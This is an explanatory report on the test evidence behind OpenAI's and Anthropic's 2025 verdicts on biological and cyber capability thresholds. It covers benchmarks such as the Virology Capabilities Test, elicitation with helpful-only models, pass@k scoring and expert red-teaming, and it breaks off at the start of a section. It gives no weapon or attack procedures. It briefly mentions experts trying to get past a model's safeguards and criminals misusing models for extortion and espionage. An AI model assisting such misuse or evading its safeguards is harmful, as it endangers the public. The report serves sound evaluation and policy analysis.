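# The test evidence behind AI laboratories' 2025 claims about biological and cyber capabilities

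## What the laboratories claimed in 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable AI models test each major new model before release for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Among other things, they test whether the model could help a person with modest training make a biological weapon, and whether it could break into computer systems or help others do so. The companies decide in advance how much of an ability would count as dangerous, and publish a verdict when they release the model.

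OpenAI reached different conclusions about its models' biological and cyber capabilities in 2025. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as having reached the danger level in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports large gains on hacking tests and describes the model as the most cyber-capable OpenAI had deployed, but the company declined to place it at the danger level for cyber.

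So OpenAI acted on biology before it had proof, but held off on cyber even as test scores rose. The biological evidence may have been stronger, or OpenAI may have held the two bodies of evidence to different standards. The wording of those standards gives some reason to believe the second explanation.

### System cards and capability thresholds

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards. Neither requires the agreement of anyone outside the company. In the *TIME* article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo stressed that policies based on such thresholds are voluntary and that Anthropic itself judges whether it has complied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude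 Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 omits some weapons-related thresholds and results that the company considers sensitive. The company shares the complete assessment only with its outside testing partners.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. High, the lower level, was the one at issue throughout 2025. It covers abilities that significantly add to existing ways of causing "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model at High, and must also tighten security around the model itself.

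In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which probably includes a biology undergraduate but not a random member of the public. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could get elsewhere, and OpenAI sets the baseline as unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021.

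A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" (roughly, systems with working defenses), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws that matter in real attacks).

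That definition does not mention novices. Unlike the biological threshold, which concerns what a person can do with a model's help, the cyber threshold concerns what a model can do with little or no human help, so the two require different tests. A developer can test automation by running a model on a simulated network and checking whether it breaks in. Testing how much a model helps novices requires human participants, a control group and ideally a biology laboratory, and no one can let the participants finish the real task.

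*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds both thresholds unclear. It says the cyber threshold "sounds pretty vague" and the biological one could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The biological ambiguity seems more serious, because a trial with a few dozen participants could establish whether most novices succeed but would almost never detect a success rate of one in ten thousand. The cyber threshold's phrase "reasonably hardened" is also open to argument, but a test designer at least knows what sort of target to build.

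Anthropic's equivalent is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect on May 14. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and at that date all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2. A model moves to ASL-3 when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The threshold is called CBRN-3, after the initials of the four kinds of weapon, and ASL-3 is the set of safeguards it triggers. Anthropic uses "ASL-3" for both, and this looser usage has become common.

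OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds are similar, but Anthropic's covers deploying a weapon as well as obtaining one, so a model must be more capable to reach it. Anthropic's testers also measure a model's help against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline. The later baseline makes a given amount of extra help harder to show.

A bigger difference is that Anthropic's policy obliges the company to show that a new model falls far enough below the threshold. If it can't, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that there may be a long period in which it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy can therefore require ASL-3 for a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, or even nearly so. OpenAI's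 framework leaves more to discretion. Test results inform the decision, but it also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. Its 2025 policy lists cyber operations as a capability that needs ongoing assessment and might later get a threshold. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company said this was mainly because it was highly uncertain whether any single cyberattack could reach the policy's standard for a catastrophe, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in one incident. No past incident had reached that standard. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures for severe harm, but it based its cyber threshold on the volume of attacks, reasoning that many ordinary ones can add up once a model automates them. Whether a cyber threshold looks premature or overdue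 therefore depends on whether harm is counted per incident or per year.

No cyber score could have put an Anthropic model over a formal threshold in 2025. The May system card made this slightly less clear by using the labels "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as shorthand for two cyber scenarios, one about unsophisticated attackers and one about states. Anthropic had dropped the shorthand by November. It has since rewritten the whole policy, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.0 to February 2026 and version 3.4 to July.

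### The verdicts

The table below lists what the two companies concluded about six models. The August entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and applies to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in the GPT-5 family.

| Date (2025) | Developer | Model | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution | No formal threshold; not "catastrophically risky" |
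| May | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | No formal threshold; not "catastrophically risky" |
| July 17 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| August 7 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| November 18 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | High | Below High; crossing expected "in the near future" |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3; below the next threshold, CBRN-4 | No formal threshold; not "catastrophically risky" |

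The cyber entry for GPT-5 is inferred from the November card. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the most cyber-capable model OpenAI had deployed and still fell short of High, GPT-5 fell short too. Claude Sonnet 4 is included because it shows that Anthropic's process could return a negative result. In the card that covered both Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company concluded that Sonnet 4, the weaker model, had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

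OpenAI and Anthropic gave fewer caveats as the year went on, and a reader who came to the subject in November could easily have mistaken a precaution for a finding. In July and August, OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence. In the introduction to its November card, it wrote only that the new model, "like other recent models", was "being treated as High capability on biology". In May, Anthropic described ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". For Opus 4.5, it said it had put the same protections in place "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities".

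By then Anthropic's doubts concerned the next threshold up, CBRN-4, which is for substantially helping the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had not crossed it, but added that this conclusion was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like".

### What "imminent" can mean

An *imminence claim* states that a dangerous capability has arrived, that the developer cannot rule it out, or that it will probably arrive within months. These are quite different claims, but it is easy to shift from one to another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, came close to doing so in his interview with Perrigo at the launch of Opus 4. He said of someone trying to make a pandemic pathogen that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Later in the interview he said, more carefully, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model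 is risky".

The strongest claim is that a model already has the capability. This needs positive evidence that people with the relevant background can do things with the model that they could not do without it. Neither company made this claim for biology when it first applied its higher safeguards, and both explicitly said they had not shown it.

The claim that nobody can rule out a dangerous capability depends on the tests as much as on the model. The model may be very capable, or the tests may be too weak to show that it isn't, and readers can't tell which from the claim alone. The claim also includes no probability, so a company that puts the chance of dangerous capability at 5% and one that puts it at 60% can both truthfully say that they cannot rule it out.

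There is a decent case for acting on the weaker claim anyway. Kaplan told Perrigo that when the company is unsure whether a model could help a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution". Needless safeguards cost some money and annoy some biologists, while missing ones could lead to a great many deaths, so it would be odd to wait for proof. But that is an argument about what a company should do under uncertainty, and judging how close the danger is still requires evidence from the tests. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July. It thought that a run of small improvements might together have carried its models over the threshold, but it couldn't show that they had.

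A claim that the capability is *months away* is a forecast. OpenAI made one for both biology and cyber in April 2025. It wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in either field, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that soon would. Three months later it was treating a model as High in biology. In November it still expected models to cross the High threshold for cyber "in the near future".

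That forecast was right about the direction of change. OpenAI later reported that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High cyber threshold, and that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a newer model. The forecast's timing is harder to judge because "the near future" has no deadline. Still, events could have proved the forecast wrong, unlike the statement "we cannot rule it out".

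The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. The strength of a forecast about cyber capabilities depends on how fast scores are rising, how far they still have to rise, and whether the tests resemble real attacks. A laboratory's statement that it could not rule out biological danger is informative only if its tests could have shown that a harmless model was harmless.

A threshold describes what a model could contribute to an attack, so none of the three readings is a forecast that an attack is near. For an attack to happen, someone has to want to carry it out, get useful answers despite the safeguards, and, in biology, obtain materials and do the laboratory work successfully. The thresholds are still connected to the likelihood of attacks. OpenAI describes the risk behind its biological threshold as a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups,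 and requires safeguards before release for that reason.

Attacks can also come before a model reaches any capability threshold. By November 2025 Anthropic had found and disrupted extortion attempts by criminals using its models, as well as an espionage campaign, partly automated by AI, that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. In the same card, it concluded that Opus 4.5 did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. Both findings can be true, because people can misuse models that do not make catastrophic damage possible.

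### The language of the tests

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds by what their results would show. A *rule-out test* checks for something that any model above the threshold for a dangerous capability should be able to do. A model that fails is therefore below the threshold, but passing shows little, since many harmless models might also pass. A *rule-in test* is harder, and passing it counts as evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, though only passing an ideal rule-in test would be sufficient proof.

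Most of the tests in the May card are rule-out tests. Anthropic explains that rule-in tests are much harder and more complex because they typically involve an *uplift trial*, an experiment comparing people who have the model with a control group who do not. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. OpenAI does not use the same labels, but it applied the same logic to cyber in November, when it said that excelling on all three of its main cyber tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

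This explains how a developer can become less certain over a year of rising scores. When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer has one less reason to be confident that the model is safe, but the result is not a reason to believe that it is dangerous. A developer with many rule-out tests and few rule-in tests will therefore tend to reach the conclusion "we cannot rule it out" about its models and remain there.

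A failed rule-out test is reassuring only if the result reflects the model's full ability. Models normally refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers the score just as ignorance does. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, refused every prompt in one of OpenAI's sets of biological questions, so the result doesn't show what it knew. Developers get around this by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. This method is imperfect, since the finished models outscored their helpful-only variants on one biology task in the May card. Anthropic tested several snapshots taken during training and gave its decision-makers all their scores.

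Besides refusals, test results depend on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software, to match what a determined attacker could get. It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. In the November cyber tests, for example, OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work across as many as ten context windows (a context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once) and credited much of the improvement to the model's ability to keep going on long tasks. An outside security firm, Irregular, also tested the model but did not have time to make full use of this feature, so its results might otherwise have been higher.

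Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the answer to a test question online instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI flagged this for ChatGPT agent, which was built to browse the web. How much contamination matters depends on the threat. Finding an answer online is weak evidence of reasoning ability, but the answer might be just as useful to a novice who needed it.

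To interpret a score, developers compare it with an *expert baseline*, the score of human specialists on the same test. These groups are small. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience for one set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, and 12 for a later set. The comparison also depends on which expert score is used. OpenAI has used the median specialist, the specialist at the 80th percentile, and the consensus of the group. On one test of practical know-how, every model it ran beat the 80th percentile but none beat the consensus, so it was fair to say either that the models outperformed experts or that they fell short of them.

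The last term is a small piece of arithmetic with large effects. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a challenge on one attempt in twenty (*p* = 0.05) has a 5% chance of solving it in a single attempt (pass@1), about a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12), and about a 79% chance in 30 (pass@30). Anthropic reported its 2025 hacking challenges at pass@30 and OpenAI reported its own at pass@12, so the companies' headline figures would not be directly comparable even if the challenges were equally hard.

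The right *k* depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. In a hacking puzzle, a model can tell when it has found the answer and can try again using only more computing time, so a high *k* seems fair. On a live network, repeated failures may alert the defenders, which is one reason OpenAI scored a test on flaws in real web applications at pass@1. A high *k* can also mislead about novices. Anthropic noted that success in at least one of many attempts may not directly help a novice who needs the model to do the whole job unaided. The problem is worse in biology, where a novice with thirty different answers to a laboratory problem, one of them correct, would have to run experiments to find out which.

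## Virology and laboratory troubleshooting tests

Many of the biology tests in the 2025 system cards measured whether a model could work out why a laboratory experiment had failed. Experiments fail often, and fixing them tends to require *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A novice can download a published procedure but may have nobody to ask when it doesn't work. A model that could give the help an experienced colleague would give would remove one obstacle to getting results in a *wet lab*, where people handle living material and chemicals.

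On written questions about virology and laboratory troubleshooting, the best models of 2025 were roughly as good as a strong individual specialist, and sometimes better, but they did worse than the pooled judgment of several specialists. Results from two of these tests seem to conflict. OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2025 outscored almost every expert who took the best-known test, but every model whose results OpenAI published in the second half of that year scored below the median expert on another test of much the same skill. Differences in how the test-makers wrote the questions and which human score they used for comparison explain most of the conflict.

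### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help a virologist who is stuck. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to identify what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

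The test covers laboratory methods useful for both legitimate research and misuse. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. The remaining methods are standard ones that researchers use every day, and SecureBio stresses that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se".

To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions tailored to the specialties that person had listed. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking tests of this type had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They still averaged only 22.1%.

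OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the experts. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%.

A score of 22.1% looks alarmingly low for virologists working in their own specialties, but the scoring is harsh. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose that a question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. That person's chance of getting the whole question right is

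*q*^6

Someone who judges 78% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judges 87% correctly would score about 43%. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and people's mistakes probably cluster. But they suggest that the experts knew much more than their score implies, and that o3's two-to-one lead could have come from a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

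The experts' answers also had to match a key based on what a few other virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes the models' performance to their training text, which contains a great deal of expert consensus scattered across papers, forums and patents. That seems plausible, though some of the experts' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the key. SecureBio itself found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the official answer.

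SecureBio used the VCT's method to build two private tests, one on general molecular biology and one on work with high-risk human pathogens. In results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, its models outscored human experts on both. The experts scored 32.4% on the molecular biology test and 30.8% on the pathogen test, while o3 scored 49.2% and 58.3%, and gpt-5-thinking scored 48.0% and 53.7%. The VCT result was therefore not limited to one set of questions, although any bias in SecureBio's method would affect all three tests.

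The models also had consistent gaps. For its July assessment of ChatGPT agent, SecureBio picked 15 VCT questions that o3 had answered correctly in no more than three of ten attempts. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent also failed on these questions, even though it could search the web. The agent did better on ten questions that SecureBio chose from World-Class Biology, its test of very rare expertise, because they depended on thorough literature searches. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

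### The new format and the dispute over saturation

In July, OpenAI reported that every model it tested had beaten the average human score of 40% on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The GPT-5 card, published in August, gave a human score of 22.1%. A reader comparing the two cards could easily conclude that OpenAI had made the test easier to pass or had compared its models with less skilled virologists.

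What had changed was the format. OpenAI explained that its earlier cards had used a version in which the test-taker selects a single answer, and that it had switched, on SecureBio's recommendation, to the version in which the test-taker must select every correct answer. Guesses and partial knowledge earn much less under the new rule, so human scores fell. All the models beat the experts in both formats. (OpenAI calls 22.1% the median expert score, while SecureBio and Anthropic call it the average.)

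Anthropic also used the harder format, and it set its level of concern at 22.1%, the experts' score. Claude Opus 4 reached that level, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released under its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic therefore described the test as saturated.

In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique of this and other biological tests. Ho and Berg thought calling VCT saturated was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement unless more than half the questions were faulty. They considered that implausible because SecureBio had reviewed the questions so carefully.

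The two sides seem to have meant different things by "saturated". A test can be saturated because models score so high that it no longer separates them, or because it no longer marks a threshold. Ho and Berg were right that VCT could still show which of two models was better. But Anthropic was using it as a rule-out test, and it stopped working as one once ordinary models passed, no matter how much higher models could still score.

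Results from older models are another reason not to treat passing VCT as proof of danger. SecureBio ran the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and found that it already beat the median virologist. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model 15 months later, and OpenAI first treated a model as High two months after that. If outscoring the median virologist were enough to cross those thresholds, the whole industry would have missed the crossing by more than a year. It seems more likely that VCT measures one ingredient of the dangerous capability, which models acquired fairly early.

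### Tests with weaker or mixed results

The clearest evidence that models fell short of experts came from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures from the research organization FutureHouse. FutureHouse took published procedures, introduced serious errors, and described the bad results that would follow. The test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions to require short written answers and gave them to the 19 scientists mentioned earlier. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%.

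No model in OpenAI's July, August or November results reached either figure. In the April 2025 card for o3, OpenAI had reported that a version of the model with web access and no refusal training scored 43%, a point above the median scientist. OpenAI later lowered that result after doing more to remove cases where the model might have found the answer online. The one-point lead meant little even before that correction, because with only 108 questions, the choice of questions could by chance move a score in that range by about nine percentage points in either direction.

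Models did much better on ProtocolQA in its original multiple-choice form. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 79.0% for humans and 76.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 matched or exceeded human scores on this version and on two related tests, which cover DNA sequences and molecular cloning. It scored well below humans on a fourth test, on interpreting scientific figures. Opus 4 therefore did not reach Anthropic's threshold, which required a model to match humans on all four.

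OpenAI also had a private set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which it wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some answers are available only to people who know the right researchers, and others only to people who have tried the procedure. As mentioned earlier, models beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63% on this test but not the consensus score of 80%. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to the consensus score, with 77%.

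The 77% score is hard to interpret because it counts refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI noted that the model would pass the 80% threshold if refusals counted as successes. The model would presumably have answered some of the refused questions correctly, but not all of them, so its true score could be on either side of the threshold.

In August, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which combines written answers with unpublished material. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a subtle or realistic mistake and the failure it caused. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only 12 people, that figure depends heavily on the third- or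 fourth-highest scorer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 40% in November, the highest score of any model, but only when OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote the 33 questions in Anthropic's weapons-knowledge test, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. Anthropic's threshold was for a model to match or beat human experts on at least 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did so on 18. Anthropic described the new models' results as well below the threshold of concern, but it considered the scoring unreliable because people had done the grading.

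A model exactly as good as the experts would be expected to win about half the questions, so winning 17 out of 33 suggests that the model was about level with people who held doctorates in the field. It was still far from Anthropic's threshold, which was set well above parity. With so few questions, the drop from 18 to 17 is no evidence of a decline.

The highest result against a threshold came from Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, in which a model has to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for a multi-step process. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 threshold, scores above 80% as evidence that a model had crossed it, and scores in between as a reason for further testing. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the upper cutoff, and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the lower safeguards, scored 55% and 63.5%.

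Both of Opus 4's scores take the best of five attempts, so they probably overstate how well the model would perform for a novice. On another SecureBio test, about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Taking the best of five would inflate a score less. The gains since Claude Sonnet 3.7 also came mainly from the parts of the tasks that involve designing genetic sequences, so they are weaker evidence that the model had become better at guiding laboratory work.

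On a more practical task, writing code for a laboratory robot, the models did no better than human experts. The experts averaged 0.22 on SecureBio's version of the test, and o3 without refusal training also scored 0.22. OpenAI reported a score of 0.15 for gpt-5-thinking, also without refusal training.

### Why the tests disagree

The table below sets out the tests for which a human comparison is available.

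| Test | Answer format | Material | Human comparison | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all correct statements | Written from experts' experience | 22.1%, average expert | o3: 43.8% |
| ProtocolQA, original | Multiple choice | Published procedures with planted errors | 79% | DeepSeek-R1: 76.9%; Claude Opus 4 at or above human level |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI version | Short written answer | Published procedures with planted errors | 42%, median expert; 54%, consensus | All models below 42% |
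| Tacit-knowledge set | Multiple choice | Unpublished | 63%, 80th percentile; 80%, consensus | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 77% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | Unpublished | 36.4%, 80th percentile | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 40% if refusals count as successes |
| Anthropic's knowledge questions | Graded by hand | Written by consultants | Experts' answers to the same questions | Claude Opus 4 better on 17 of 33 |

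Answer format explains part of the pattern. On ProtocolQA, models scored at about human level on multiple-choice questions but below the median expert when they had to write their own answers. The human score also fell, from 79% to 42%, though different people took the two versions. A list of options helps anyone who can recognize a good answer but couldn't have produced it, and it may help models more than people. The written version is closer to real use because a novice in the lab has no list of options.

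VCT's multiple-choice format does not make it easy. SecureBio can run the test in several formats, and VCT used the one that models found hardest, which requires selecting every correct statement. Ho and Berg point out that models found written answers easier. Even in the hardest format, o3 doubled the experts' score.

Memorization seems a poor explanation for the models' high scores. If models were mostly repeating text from their training, they should do best on published procedures. Yet they did worst relative to experts on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures, and comparatively well on the two OpenAI tests made from unpublished material. The comparison isn't clean, because the tests also differed in format and in the groups of experts.

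The choice of human score to compare models against probably matters most. OpenAI calculated a consensus score on two tests, ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge set, and no model beat it on either one unless refusals were counted as successes. On VCT, the right answers are the ones the question writers and reviewers agreed on, so as a group these people would score close to 100%, far above o3's 43.8%. Compared with individual experts, models beat nearly all of them on VCT and at least four in five on the tacit-knowledge set. Models roughly matched individual experts on Anthropic's 33 questions and were clearly behind only on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA.

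The individual specialist seems the more relevant comparison for the threat the laboratories had in mind, because a novice working alone cannot consult a panel of virologists and would gain a great deal from even one competent adviser. But neither kind of expert score corresponds to the official thresholds, which concern uplift to novices.

Grading also adds some noise. A computer can mark a list of selected statements without judgment, but a person or a model has to decide whether a written answer is good enough. Anthropic used outside experts to grade its 33 questions and didn't fully trust the result. For a separate set of long questions about biological threats, OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader, after adjusting the grading guide and checking the model's marks against those of a biosecurity expert. OpenAI also warns that its error bars can be too narrow on small tests, because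 they mainly reflect how a model's answers vary between attempts at the same question and do not fully reflect how the score might change with different questions.

### From test scores to novices

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies. They found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological test results. Among the public tests, they considered VCT much more informative than the set that contains ProtocolQA, because VCT's questions target practical know-how relevant to creating viruses.

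It isn't clear that the planted errors in ProtocolQA resemble the mistakes people really make, and an attacker could look up the correct version of a published procedure. OpenAI also blocked certain websites while models took the test, a restriction that a novice would not face. Failures on ProtocolQA, the test that offered the most reassurance in 2025, may therefore be the ones that would hinder a real attacker least. OpenAI did not consider those failures decisive, since it treated its models as High in biology while they were still failing the test.

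A more general objection is that no written test can measure manual skill. Some tacit knowledge is physical, such as the feel for a technique that comes from practice, and a model can't acquire or convey it by choosing the right statements from a list. Skeptics also point out that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely address either obstacle, but suspect that skeptics overstate both. They think expert virologists don't see manual skill as clearly more important than other bottlenecks, and that quite a few people already have access to suitable laboratories.

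They concluded that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. This seems right and fits the logic of rule-out tests.

SecureBio bases its case for VCT on how young researchers get through failed experiments. It says they show their images and notes to several colleagues, each of whom knows a particular technique well. VCT imitates those conversations, and virologists wrote its questions about the problems people are most likely to get wrong without experienced guidance. If novices get stuck on those problems, a model that answers the questions well removes a real obstacle.

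SecureBio concedes it is partly true that anyone able to ask questions as detailed as VCT's must already know a lot of virology. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert troubleshooting becomes the main need. This is the weakest step in its argument, because VCT does not test beginners. Its questions come with the relevant details already selected and usually an image attached, and a novice may not know which details to mention.

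SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they didn't currently use language models in their work. At least one model had already matched the median virologist by then, so either the models were less useful than their scores suggested or the virologists hadn't noticed what the models could do. SecureBio leans toward the second explanation, describing the technology's spread among researchers as slow.

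*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, points out that benchmarks do not show whether novices can get expert-level answers from a model and apply them over a long task. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

### Scores in 2026

VCT scores have kept rising, though not dramatically. The November 2025 figure below comes from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks results on the test. The other figures come from SecureBio.

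| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the test, and the second from any company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so, according to SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next flagship outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

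These results support Ho and Berg's view that VCT could still separate models in 2025, but the separation has been small. The best VCT score rose by about ten percentage points in the 14 months after o3, while the World-Class Biology score rose from 44% for o3 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may be improving more slowly at practical troubleshooting than at recalling rare knowledge. Disputed answers in VCT may also be holding scores down, in which case the models are better than their scores suggest.

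Human scores can no longer help decide between those explanations. When a model that has outscored every available expert disagrees with the answer key, it is unclear who should judge which is right. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring such models' scientific abilities among the field's most pressing and neglected problems.

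## Expert red-teaming in biology

In *red-teaming*, the tester chooses questions along the way, rather than in advance as on a written test. In biology, specialists question a model for hours or days, press it on weak or surprising answers, and then judge how much it would help someone who wanted to cause harm. They usually deliver a written opinion, sometimes with ratings.

Developers also use "red-teaming" for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI had 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety try that on ChatGPT agent. The exercises in the table below instead aimed to find out how much help the model could give, and most used a helpful-only version of it. Besides Deloitte and SecureBio, the testers included Signature Science, a firm specializing in national security work in the life sciences, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body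 that tests AI models.

| Date | Model | Judges | Time | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Deloitte staff, number not given | Three days | Whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would raise the risk |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | One bioengineering and biosecurity expert | Two days | Help for experts developing novel threats |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Signature Science experts, number not given | Not given | Help with designing novel threats |
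| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Two SecureBio virologists | About 10 hours | Willingness to answer, and limits of its knowledge |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | 3 to 5 hours each | Success on tasks, and help for different kinds of user |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One bioengineering and biosecurity expert | Two days | Help for experts developing novel threats |
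| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | At least 2 to 3 days within one week | Accuracy of protocols, and creative ideas for threats |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | More than a dozen experts | Not given | Help for people seeking to cause large-scale harm |

### What the experts concluded

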